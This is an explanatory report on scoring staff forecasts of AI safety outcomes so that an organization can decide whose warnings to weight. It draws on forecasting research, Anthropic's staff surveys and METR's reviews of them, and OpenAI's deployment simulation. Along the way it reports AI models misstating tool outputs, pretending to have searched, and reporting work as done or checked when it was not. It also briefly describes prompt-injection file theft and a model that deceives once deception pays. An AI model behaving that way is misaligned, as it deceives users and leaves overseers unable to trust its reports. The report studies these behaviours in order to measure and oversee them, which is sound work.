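# Scoring past safety predictions to decide whose warnings an organization should weight

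## Why score warnings, and the terms needed

Track-record weighting is a proposal for deciding which internal safety warnings an organization should take most seriously. Staff assign probabilities to specific bad outcomes. The organization records these predictions, scores them once the outcomes are known, and gives more weight to warnings from those who predicted well. This report considers companies that build risky technology, such as developers of large AI models. Most of the evidence comes from weather forecasting, intelligence analysis and engineering, where people have been scoring predictions for longer.

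Here, a *warning* is a claim that a decision or a model carries a serious risk, made to change what the organization does. It may or may not include a probability. Warnings are easy to make, but acting on them can be very expensive if it means delaying a release or abandoning a training run. No organization can investigate every worry its staff raise, and without a deliberate method for choosing, it will tend to favor warnings from people who are senior, articulate or persistent.

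People can mistake one person's persistence for wide agreement. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) showed 177 students comments from a supposed focus group of New Jersey homeowners, all in favour of preserving open land. Some students read one comment from one man, some read three comments from three men, and the rest read the same three comments, all from one man. When asked what share of the state's homeowners agreed, they gave average answers of 57%, 72% and 66%. Two more comments from the same man raised the estimate more than half as much as comments from two other men, and the pattern held among students who correctly remembered how many people they had read. The experiment measured how popular an opinion seemed, not whether it was right. But a safety committee could make the same mistake if it judges how widely a concern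 is shared by how often the concern is raised. On eloquence, Weaver and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people more readily accepted a statement as true if it rhymed or if the print was easy to read.

Whether better-regarded experts are more accurate is harder to settle. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, had 123 experts in health, ecology and biosecurity rate themselves and one another on how well each would answer factual questions in their field, then answer the questions. The experts largely agreed on the ranking, even in workshops where they knew each other only from a one-minute introduction. Across the six workshops, the correlation between a person's standing and their error ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it (a negative number means that the better-regarded people were closer to the truth).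 None of these correlations was statistically significant. But the groups were small, with five to ten questions each, and nine of the twelve correlations were negative, so the study could have missed a modest relationship.

Other results are similarly mixed. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* found no clear difference in accuracy by title, age or affiliation among 76 experts, and *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* detected no link between accuracy and education, publications or experience. But *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from an intelligence unit and found that senior analysts were somewhat better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Senior analysts scored 0.951 and junior analysts 0.909, on a scale where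 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Rank is probably a weak indicator of accuracy.

Leading a project may even make a person worse at forecasting how it will go. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* reports that scientists leading clinical trials gave their own trials, on average, a 72% chance of closing on time, but about 13% did.

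### From a worry to a decision

In an invented example, a company is about to release an AI model that can operate a customer's computer. Ana, a security engineer, worries that the model will obey instructions hidden in web pages and send private files to strangers. She first puts it as "this isn't safe to ship", which nobody could mark right or wrong. She and a colleague then turn it into a question: if the model ships on 1 March, will the security team confirm by 31 May at least one case in which hidden instructions caused it to send a customer's private file to an outsider?

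The rewriting matters because about a fifth of the numerical forecasts in the unit that Mandel and Barnes studied had no clear outcome. The usual reason was that the analysts had not defined the event precisely enough.

Now people can answer with a *forecast*, a stated probability that a defined event will happen by a stated date. Ana says 70%. Ben, who runs product testing and outranks her, says 20%. These are *conditional forecasts* because they apply only if the company makes a stated decision, in this case to ship. The company ships. In April a customer reports a stolen file, the security team confirms the cause, and the company *resolves* the question as yes. Resolving a question means settling it as yes, no or void by rules fixed in advance. If Ana ultimately fears theft on a huge scale, the theft of this one file is a *precursor*, a less severe and more frequent event on the path to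 that catastrophe.

Ana scores 0.09 and Ben 0.64, on a scale where lower is better. Ana may have been lucky, so the company keeps asking questions. Suppose that after sixty questions her average is clearly better than his. Each now has a *track record*, meaning all of a person's resolved forecasts with their scores. The company decides to give Ana twice Ben's *weight*, which is how much one person's forecast counts when the company combines several forecasts or ranks warnings for attention.

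Then the next model comes along, with a similar question. Ana says 30%, Ben 6%. Combining such numbers into one is *pooling*, and the plain average is 18%. With the weights it is (2 × 30 + 6) / 3 = 22%. If the company's rule is to hold a release for another month of testing whenever the figure tops 20%, the weights have just changed what it does. (Had it held the first release because of Ana's warning, the question would have come out void, and she would have earned no score at all.)

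### What a good forecast is, and two ways to grade one

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a person is calibrated, about a fifth of the events they give a 20% chance will happen. *Discrimination* is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A person can have either without the other. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) lists ten weather forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. Someone who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would have shown no discrimination, so their forecasts would not have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. That person would only have been repeating the *base rate*, which is how often events of that kind have happened in the past.

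A forecaster who says 40% before every event that happens and 10% before every event that doesn't separates the two perfectly, even though the probabilities are wrong. A manager who notices the pattern can correct them. The analysts in Mandel and Barnes had a milder version of this problem. They separated the cases well but gave probabilities too close to 50%. Moving their forecasts away from 50% (changing 75% to 90%, for instance) cut the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency from about 13 percentage points to under 5. No comparable correction exists for a forecaster who can't tell which events will happen and which won't.

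The *Brier score* takes in both qualities at once. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

For Ana's first forecast: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25, which makes it a convenient *baseline*, meaning a simple rule or an AI forecaster whose score a person must beat to show skill. The clinical trial leaders averaged 0.52 on whether their trials would finish on time, so they would have done much better by saying 50% every time. Brier added up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2. On the modern scale, his ten forecasts score about 0.095, compared with 0.21 for saying 30% every time.

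The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better:

log score = average of ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

For Ana: ln(0.7) = −0.36. For Ben: ln(0.2) = −1.61.

The Brier score and the log score differ most for probabilities near 0% or 100%. Someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a bad Brier score on that question but can improve their average with later predictions. Their average log score, however, stays at minus infinity no matter how well they predict afterward.

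Both are *proper scoring rules*, formulas under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting their true belief. For the Brier score this takes three lines. Suppose Ana believes the probability is *q* and reports *p*. She expects a score of (1 − *p*)² with probability *q*, and *p*² with probability 1 − *q*:

expected score = *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

= *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*

= (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

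Her report doesn't affect the last term, and the squared term is smallest, at zero, when *p* = *q*. So she gets her best expected score only by reporting what she believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule with this property strictly proper. The log score is also strictly proper.

A company could easily pick a formula that fails this test, such as the plain gap between *p* and the outcome, without squaring it. If Ana believes the probability is 70%, she expects a gap of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 when she says 70%, but only 0.30 when she says 100%. Since a smaller gap is a better score, the company would be training its staff to exaggerate.

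The algebra assumes that Ana cares only about her score. If she also wants to stop the release, she has a reason to say 90%, and no formula of this kind removes that reason. The formula also treats errors in both directions equally, even when one of them is a disaster. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, report that some scholars want rules that punish underestimates of extreme risks more heavily. Karger and his coauthors would instead keep the forecasts neutral and let decision-makers apply their caution afterwards. That seems right for a company too. In the example, the caution is in the 20% threshold, where anyone can see it and argue about it, and nobody has to guess how much Ana raised her forecast to be safe.

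### Where the idea comes from

Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where people had been arguing for half a century about how to verify forecasts. He complained that the existing scores tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system" when they should have been studying the weather, and he wanted a score that gave them no reason to. When members of the bureau tried his score on experimental rain forecasts, some objected. Brier attributed this partly to disillusionment at finding how rarely anyone could forecast rain confidently. Gneiting and Raftery trace the general theory of proper scoring back at least to a 1952 paper by Good, which also proposed the log score.

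Engineers faced a similar problem. Serious nuclear accidents are too rare to provide enough data, so people who model them have to ask experts for estimates and decide which experts to believe. Roger Cooke's 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty* became a standard reference. His method tests experts on questions whose answers the analyst can check. In 2000, he and Goossens published a guide to using structured expert judgement in modelling the consequences of accidents. Burgman and colleagues drew on this work for their workshops.

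In the largest trial, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, sponsored four geopolitical forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015, with questions such as who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes more than a million forecasts that one team collected. According to a government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, five research teams recruited thousands of people, who answered about 100 questions a year. Every day the teams sent their forecasts to an independent evaluator, who compared them with the unweighted average of a separate group's forecasts. After two years the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, was beating that benchmark by about 70%. It weighted people by past accuracy and called those it selected for top accuracy *superforecasters*. Whether their edge lasts is a separate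 question. Some firms have also tried *internal prediction markets*, in which employees trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and the price serves as a forecast.

The 70% reflects more than weighting, because the winning team also trained its forecasters and pushed pooled probabilities towards 0 or 100%. IARPA (2017) later highlighted the finding that averaging forecasts from the historically most accurate forecasters is more accurate than relying on individual forecasters, but that result also mixes the benefit of a good record with the benefit of averaging.

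Scoring forecasts has not spread far, even in intelligence, the field that paid for the tournaments. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, note that most intelligence organizations still do not track their own accuracy. Mandel and Barnes had suggested that this is because analysts seldom put numbers on their forecasts, nobody routinely records the outcomes, and some people may worry about what a scorecard would reveal.

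### Trust the record, or judge the argument?

Suppose Ana and Ben have each written a long memo and the memos disagree. One instinct is to go with whoever has been right more often. The other is to read both memos and ignore the names at the top. Both are respectable. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered how a layperson should choose between rival experts, and his five tests, as *A Paradigm for Your Thoughts* lists them, include examining the arguments and checking the track record. (The other three are the consensus among experts, independent evidence of expertise, and signs of bias.)

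One reason to score past predictions is that the executives who act on technical warnings often can't reliably tell a sound one from an unsound one, which is partly why they need the staff who write them. Executives who judge a warning by its memo can also be swayed by how well it is written and by their own wish to ship. A score is at least based on what happened. Burgman and colleagues found a relatively accurate person in each of their groups but could not identify that person by reputation, and they concluded that the only way to do so is to test people.

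Those who would rather judge the argument can point out that a warning usually contains more than a probability. If Ana can make the model leak a file on a test machine, her past scores are irrelevant. A new hire with no record may still have spotted the flaw. In all six of Burgman's workshops, average accuracy improved after the experts discussed the questions and cross-examined one another, which suggests that reasons matter. Karger and colleagues expect generalists with strong records to out-predict specialists, but suspect that specialists are better at working out which early signs to watch for. If they are right, a company that listened only to its best scorers could lose the people most likely to notice a new danger.

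If someone can check the argument behind a warning in time, the company should check it, regardless of who wrote it. The decision is harder when two competent people disagree and no test will settle the matter before the release date. If the company ignores their past predictions, seniority and repetition will still influence whom it believes. Their records are a better guide if success on questions that resolve within months carries over to the dangers the company most needs to hear about, but that is much less certain than the arithmetic of scoring.

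## Turning a safety worry into a question that can be settled

Ana had to turn "this isn't safe to ship" into a precise question before anyone could score her on it. The public forecasting site Metaculus gives a useful test of precision in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, which is whether a clairvoyant who could see the future would be able to say definitively if the event happened. Metaculus lists "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" among the questions that have difficulty passing. A clairvoyant could see everything the AI will do and still not know what counts as a goal, or how to tell a supplied goal from a new one.

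Metaculus replaces a question too broad to settle with several narrow ones that can be settled. The narrow questions miss part of the original worry, because no short list of measurable events covers everything an engineer has in mind.

### What the writer has to fix in advance

Each narrow question needs an observable event, a threshold, a deadline, a data source, a judge, and rules for when the question is void.

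A threshold is most useful where informed people disagree about whether events will cross it. *Best practices for question writing* gives an example of a bad question, which asks whether global investment in AI research will be under $100 trillion in 2020. The whole world economy produced less than $100 trillion that year. If everyone answers 99%, the question can't separate good forecasters from bad ones.

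The question should have a calendar date as its deadline and a carefully chosen data source. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* has writers decide whether they want to forecast what a particular source will report or what is actually true. These can differ, since an incident log might be empty because nothing went wrong or because nobody was looking. If the writer cares about the truth, the question should name a second source in case the first one fails.

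It is safer to name a question's judge at the start and to pick someone who neither made a forecast nor runs the project. Metaculus, for example, doesn't let authors settle their own questions. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about whether restaurants would regularly sell meat grown from cultured cells. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what "regularly" meant, or even what a "restaurant" was, and an arbiter had to decide. The same argument would be worse inside a company, because one side's release may depend on the answer.

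Even careful writers have to void some questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) write in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that Metaculus has historically voided about 8% of its questions. They built an AI system that wrote 1,499 questions about current affairs, and had an expert check 100 of them by hand. The expert voided three, all because the data wasn't available (in one case because a US government shutdown had stopped its collection). So the most valuable rule for voiding is probably the one that covers the loss of a data source.

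Most of the work is in writing the questions. The same system began with 14,073 draft questions and kept about a tenth of them after automated checks for ambiguity, triviality and duplication. Settling a question by hand, with AI help, took 13 minutes on average.

### A worked example

At the invented company where Ana and Ben work, the training team wants to change the *reward*, the score that training pushes a model to raise. The new reward would give more credit for finishing tasks. Carla, a researcher, objects that "this change to the reward will make the model deceptive."

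Even a clairvoyant couldn't settle the question, because "deceptive" is too vague. Carla can borrow a narrower definition from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that measures how often the company's models misbehave in ChatGPT conversations. One of its categories is "lying about tools", which means misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result. Another is claiming to have completed a task without doing so.

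Suppose the current model misstates a tool's output in 2% of the tasks on the company's honesty test, and in 65 of every 100,000 replies to customers. (The second figure is the real one for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.) The new model should ship on 1 June 2027. Carla and a colleague write four questions:

1. The team will train two small models that are identical except for the reward. When it runs the honesty test on both by 31 March 2027, will the one with the new reward misstate tool outputs at least twice as often?
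2. When the team runs the test's 2,000 tasks on the full-size model by 30 April 2027, will that model misstate a tool's output in at least 4% of them?
3. In a random sample of 100,000 replies to customers between 8 and 22 June 2027, will the company's automated grader flag at least 130 for misstating a tool's output?
4. By 31 August 2027, will the incident team confirm at least one case in which a customer lost money or data because the model claimed to have done work it hadn't done?

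Carla said the change would *make* the model deceptive, and only the first question isolates the effect of the change. The rates in the other questions could rise for unrelated reasons, such as new training data. The first question is also the only one the company can still settle if it takes her advice and drops the new reward.

The threshold of 130 is double the current rate of 65. If nothing changed, a sample of 100,000 replies would usually produce between 50 and 80 flags, so a threshold of 70 would leave the result largely to chance. The dates also matter, because Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates for a single model often varied more over time than from one model to the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI adjusted the models' instructions. The third question uses their two-week window, from 7 to 21 days after release. The company also has to freeze the grader, because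 if someone rewrites its instructions in May, the June figure won't be comparable with the old 65.

Carla's draft still leaves some cases unclear. *Best practices for question writing* describes a question about whether an incident in the South China Sea would cost lives. The question was meant to be about political conflict, but a battleship accidentally running over a fishing boat would have counted. Carla's fourth question has a similar problem, because a customer might lose a file after the model made an honest mistake about what it had done. The judge needs to know in advance whether that counts.

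The same guide warns about questions that depend on something trivial. A forecast of when an AI will beat people at the game Angry Birds may depend mostly on whether anyone competent tries. In Carla's case, the evaluation team might be too busy to run the test by 30 April. If so, the question should be void, since resolving it as "no" would reward people for predicting the team's workload.

Writing the questions can be useful before anyone scores them. If Carla puts 15% on each, her colleagues learn that she is less alarmed than she sounded. She might instead say that none of the four events captures her fear, which is of a model that behaves well until deception would benefit it. Her colleagues then learn that the four events are at best *precursors* to what worries her.

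### Why four questions are not enough

Suppose an event really has a 70% chance of happening. Carla says 70% and a colleague says 60%. There is a 30% chance it won't happen, and then the colleague will get the better score. Bosse and colleagues make the general point that each question has only one outcome, so it takes many questions to tell a good forecaster from a slightly worse one.

Those questions also have to resolve soon, because a record that can't be scored until 2040 can't help with next spring's release. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* could report accuracy for only 38 questions from the largest forecasting tournament on existential risk, the near-term ones that had resolved.

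Carla's four questions say less about her judgment than four independent questions would, because they will tend to come out the same way. If the new reward does what she fears, she will probably be right on most of them, and one good guess will look like several. Bosse and colleagues therefore want outcomes to be as independent as possible. In a company, that means spreading questions over different models, teams and kinds of failure.

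An AI developer can ask its staff to predict the results of the tests it runs before every release. It can also ask how often the model will misbehave after release, which it can measure, and what will appear in its incident log. If it assigns its models formal risk levels, it can ask whether those levels will change.

### Predicting test results before running the tests

Tests that nobody has run yet are the quickest source of such questions, because the answer can arrive within days. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), Alan Chan proposed a formal version for GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance. In his *prediction evaluations*, a team sees how a model did on one set of tests and predicts how it will do on a different set. A judge then runs the second set and grades the predictions. For instance, the first set might measure how much a model helps with certain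 chemical weapons, and the second might cover different ones. The idea is that a team that can't predict its model's behavior on new tests probably can't predict it in the real world either.

In Chan's main example, a regulator examines a developer. The developer predicts, yes or no, whether the model will succeed at each task. If the predictions are little better than coin flips, the regulator might demand more testing or block the release. Chan also suggests that developers try the exercise internally.

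The predictors mustn't be able to run the tests themselves. Chan suggests giving them only a general description of the tests, or limiting their time, their computing power or their access to the model. He expects less cheating inside a company than under a regulator, though that could change once a good score brings influence. He also proposes counting predictors as successful if they beat a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. That standard would suit a company well, because an engineer who works with a model every day ought to predict its behavior better than someone who knows only those facts.

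Chan questions whether asking people to predict test results is worthwhile, since a developer who isn't sure that its tests reflect the real world could just run more tests. That objection is weaker when the aim is to find out whose judgment to trust, because the developer will run the tests anyway and collecting a few predictions beforehand takes little effort.

His other, more serious doubt is that accuracy may not differ enough between predictors to be worth measuring, and that perhaps nobody can predict test results well. If everyone at the company scores about the same, the company has no basis for giving anyone's warnings extra weight. A company could find this out with little effort by scoring predictions on a few dozen tests.

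### Forecasting misbehavior after release

OpenAI has already made and checked forecasts of how its models would behave with real users. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method, called deployment simulation. The company takes recent conversations between users and the previous model, removes that model's reply, and has the new model write another. An automated grader measures the share of new replies that show a given kind of misbehavior, and that share is the forecast. After release, OpenAI checks the forecast by running the same grader on a sample of real conversations with the new model.

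On 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior by the model. They later improved the simulation and, on 20 April, filed the revised forecasts that they report. The model was already out by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes.

Some forecasts were very good. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools in 198 of every 100,000 replies, up from 65 under GPT-5.2, and the real rate was 207. The worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. OpenAI reports a median error factor of 1.5 across several releases. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7.

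Assuming that nothing would change from GPT-5.2 predicted GPT-5.4's rates about as well as the simulation did. By the rates that Williams and colleagues list, this "no change" baseline also has a median error factor of about 1.5. The simulation did not beat it on the scoring rule they had registered, a form of the log score. The simulation did better on the larger changes, which matter more, coming closer than the baseline on eight of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5.

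The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that earlier models had handled badly. The 13 cases were limited to types of disallowed content, such as hate or extremism, whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Nobody can apply that threshold before release, because nobody yet knows which rates will change that much. Without the threshold, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing tests in 16. Nine of the 13 cases come from earlier releases, for which the team ran the simulation after the fact.

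Nor can the method say much about rare events. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

All these scores belong to a method, and no employee earned or lost anything by them. But staff could easily answer the same questions. Before each release, the company could show them the current model's rate for each kind of misbehavior and ask how likely it is that the new model's rate will be at least 1.5 times as high. With OpenAI's list, that would give twenty questions per release. (Someone should double-check the starting rates. Williams and colleagues at first registered one of GPT-5.2's as 74 per 100,000 when it was really 267.7, a slip that flattered their method.)

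A company would benefit from asking everyone twice, before and after they see the simulation's forecasts. The first answers would show who can forecast as well as the simulation, and the second would show who can improve on its forecasts. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. An engineer who knew about those differences might have guessed that the simulation's forecast of 1.7 for calculator hacking was far too low, and a company would want to identify that engineer.

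### How a reasonable question goes wrong

Formal risk levels look like ideal material, since they concern the dangers that people most want to forecast. A survey by the website AI Digest shows what can go wrong with them. Between November 2024 and January 2025 it collected forecasts from 421 people, many of them fairly new to AI work. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, give the wording of the questions, which included whether OpenAI would report higher risk levels for its models by 31 December 2025. The levels came from the company's own safety framework and described each model before safeguards. Epoch AI, a research group, later published the results:

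| Risk area | Rise in level | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the framework, dropping persuasion as a category and redefining the chemical and biological one. In May, Binksmith and colleagues announced that they wouldn't be able to settle either question. They voided the persuasion question, but the final results count the chemical and biological one as a yes. Someone who had given it a 30% chance would get a Brier score of 0.49, which is poor.

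Either ruling was defensible, but the organizers had to choose after the forecasts were in. They could have avoided this by adding a sentence to the question, such as "If OpenAI redefines a category, its closest successor will count, and if there is no successor, the question will be void."

The 30% forecast may have been reasonable, since events with a 30% chance do happen. But Epoch AI reviewed the forecasters' reasons and concluded that they had mostly underestimated how much AI models could help people with only basic training create such weapons. To a lesser extent, some had expected OpenAI to be reluctant to report a higher risk. The question combined a forecast about biology with a forecast about what a company would disclose, and a person could be right about one and wrong about the other.

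This problem is worse inside a company, because some of the forecasters may sit on the committee that sets the risk level. It would be better to ask forecasters to predict the test results that are supposed to determine the level, rather than the committee's decision.

People can misread even a clearly worded question. The same survey had a question about AI companies' *annualized* revenue at the end of 2025, meaning one month's revenue times twelve. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third overall, later wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had taken it to mean total revenue for the year, though she doubts that this changed her answer. Since even a top forecaster can make this mistake, a company should have a colleague explain each new question back to its author before anyone makes a forecast.

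## Collecting forecasts from staff

Even a well-written question can produce useless answers if the company collects them badly. The result can change depending on who is surveyed, which answers they can choose from and who gets follow-up questions. A staff survey that the AI developer Anthropic ran in early 2026 had several such problems, and the company disclosed enough about it for outsiders to find them.

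### Sixteen opinions on Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had to judge whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If it could, Anthropic's safety policy required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing the wrong goals. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out this ability, so it based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

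In the survey, Anthropic asked 16 people whether three months of work on the model's tools and supporting software could turn it into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Several of the five more optimistic respondents had given other answers that conflicted with this optimism, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic reported that when it contacted all five, each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It also reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

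Some of that drop from five to zero was probably justified, since people do misread questions. But the eleven who said "unlikely" could have misread it too, perhaps by picturing a senior researcher, and Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. Double-checking only the alarming answers can't increase the number of alarmed staff, so any change it makes will be a decrease.

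Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was under the threshold, but it called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

### What METR found wrong

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the argument that Anthropic built on this survey. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In May, METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one that accounted for corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

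The most damaging objection is that the lowest answer option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a person who thought the chance was 1% and a person who thought it was 45% had to pick the same answer. Sixteen such answers can't establish that a risk is very low, and they would be just as useless for a track record. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% earns a Brier score of 0.0001 and a forecast of 45% earns 0.2025, but nobody could tell from the answers which score each person had earned.

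The updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also criticizes the survey's wording. The survey's title included the safety level at stake, and its first line said that staff's answers would be a main input in ruling that level in or out. The heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this wording might nudge people towards understating what the model could do, but rated it a minor issue, along with the small sample and the follow-up conversations. People may feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

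One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering something different, and counted the missing answer as a no. METR treated this as a significant issue in its original review. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one did not answer.

Two more objections were about the argument itself. The first was that a model could speed up AI research enormously without replacing researchers, for instance by running every experiment while people chose the direction. The second was that Anthropic had assumed, without argument, that automated AI research would arrive before automated research in other dangerous fields.

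Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 pointed that way, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. On the risk report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It recommended letting people answer with any percentage, or at least adding an option such as "less than 1%". It also wanted more respondents, neutral wording, and a description of how long each person had used the model. And it suggested tracking other signs of progress, such as the efficiency of training methods and spending on AI research. (Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication, which METR hopes to end in future arrangements. It removed nothing.)

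### Can staff judge their own productivity?

METR doubted that staff could have answered accurately even on a better form, because of its experience running experiments on how AI affects programmers. In the best known experiment, from 2025, 16 experienced developers worked through 246 tasks on open-source software they knew well, and for each task METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut it by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer with AI than without it.

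That result is out of date as a measure of AI tools. In February 2026, METR reported that a follow-up experiment suggested a speed-up, but it didn't trust the size of the estimate. By then, many developers were unwilling to submit tasks they might have to do without AI, so the experiment was missing the tasks most suited to AI. The 2025 study is still relevant because people who had just finished the work were wrong about whether a tool had helped them. Anthropic's 16 respondents estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%. Differences between their jobs explain some of that range, but nobody can say how much.

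This is a reason to ask staff about events that someone else will measure, as Carla did when she asked how often a model would misstate a tool's output. A question about a person's impression of their own productivity never gets a definite answer to score forecasts against.

### What changed with later models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model announced in April, reports a similar survey of 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its supporting software. In the previous survey, the numbers fell after Anthropic discussed the answers with respondents. Anthropic suspected the same would happen this time but chose not to hold those discussions.

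Keeping the first answers unchanged was an improvement, because they show what people thought before anyone questioned them. But Anthropic still assumed it knew which way a discussion would change those answers.

The threshold had changed as well. For Opus 4.6 it was the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. By April it was the ability to replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or to speed up AI progress dramatically, for example by doubling it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists a further update. A company may have good reasons to revise its policy, but to learn whose forecasts hold up, it should keep asking some questions in their old wording alongside the new ones.

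Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, compared with having no AI. The average answer was about four times. The company argued that this was far from doubling the pace of AI progress, partly because progress also depends on computing power for experiments. It estimated that doubling the pace in this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

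*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, objects that outsiders can't tell what "four times" means. It could mean that AI is as useful to the company as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. In that case, the post estimates, AI progress would run at about 1.75 times its normal speed, and a gain of about 5.3 times would double it. It could also mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, which is much less impressive because people use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

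On the first reading, Redwood's own rough guess was 1.55 times, and it believed that the estimates of Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about the question were closer to 1.5 than to 4. It asked Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people had spent on it, or to say plainly if the survey was low-effort. It said that ideally an outside body would run the same survey at several AI companies.

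Redwood Research would rather hear from employees who understand the definitions than from an unbiased sample. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had instead deliberately included staff beyond the model's heaviest users, because the heaviest users' work might be unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged that people who have hardly used a model can't judge it well. Track records would make this choice easier, because a company could ask a wide range of staff and use their scores to decide who was worth listening to.

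In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 gave no survey count when it discussed automated research. The company relied mainly on its daily experience with the model. It also cited internal measures of how much AI was speeding up its work, which it said it couldn't fully publish for competitive reasons. To illustrate the model's weaknesses, it searched 886 uses by staff for mistakes. In 41 of them the model had stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as done or checked when it wasn't. Counts like these would make much better forecasting questions than whether a model could replace a researcher. Before the next model arrives, staff could predict how many such cases the same search will find.

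METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2, released in November, using its own tests, a questionnaire and a researcher interview. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. People may speak more freely to an outsider than to their employer, though Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before publication.

Anthropic reports totals and comments from its surveys on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but no plan to score the answers later. The main question would have been very hard to score, because someone would have had to spend three months improving the model's software and then try the replacement. OpenAI did score its forecasts of misbehavior, but they came from a simulation rather than from staff. Weighting staff by their records requires both their own forecasts and a later check.

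### A better procedure

The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is a way to question a group of experts. They answer privately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a newer version that adds open discussion. Each person first studies the question and answers alone. The group then sees all the answers and discusses the reasons behind them. Finally, everyone privately gives a second answer, and the organizer averages the second answers.

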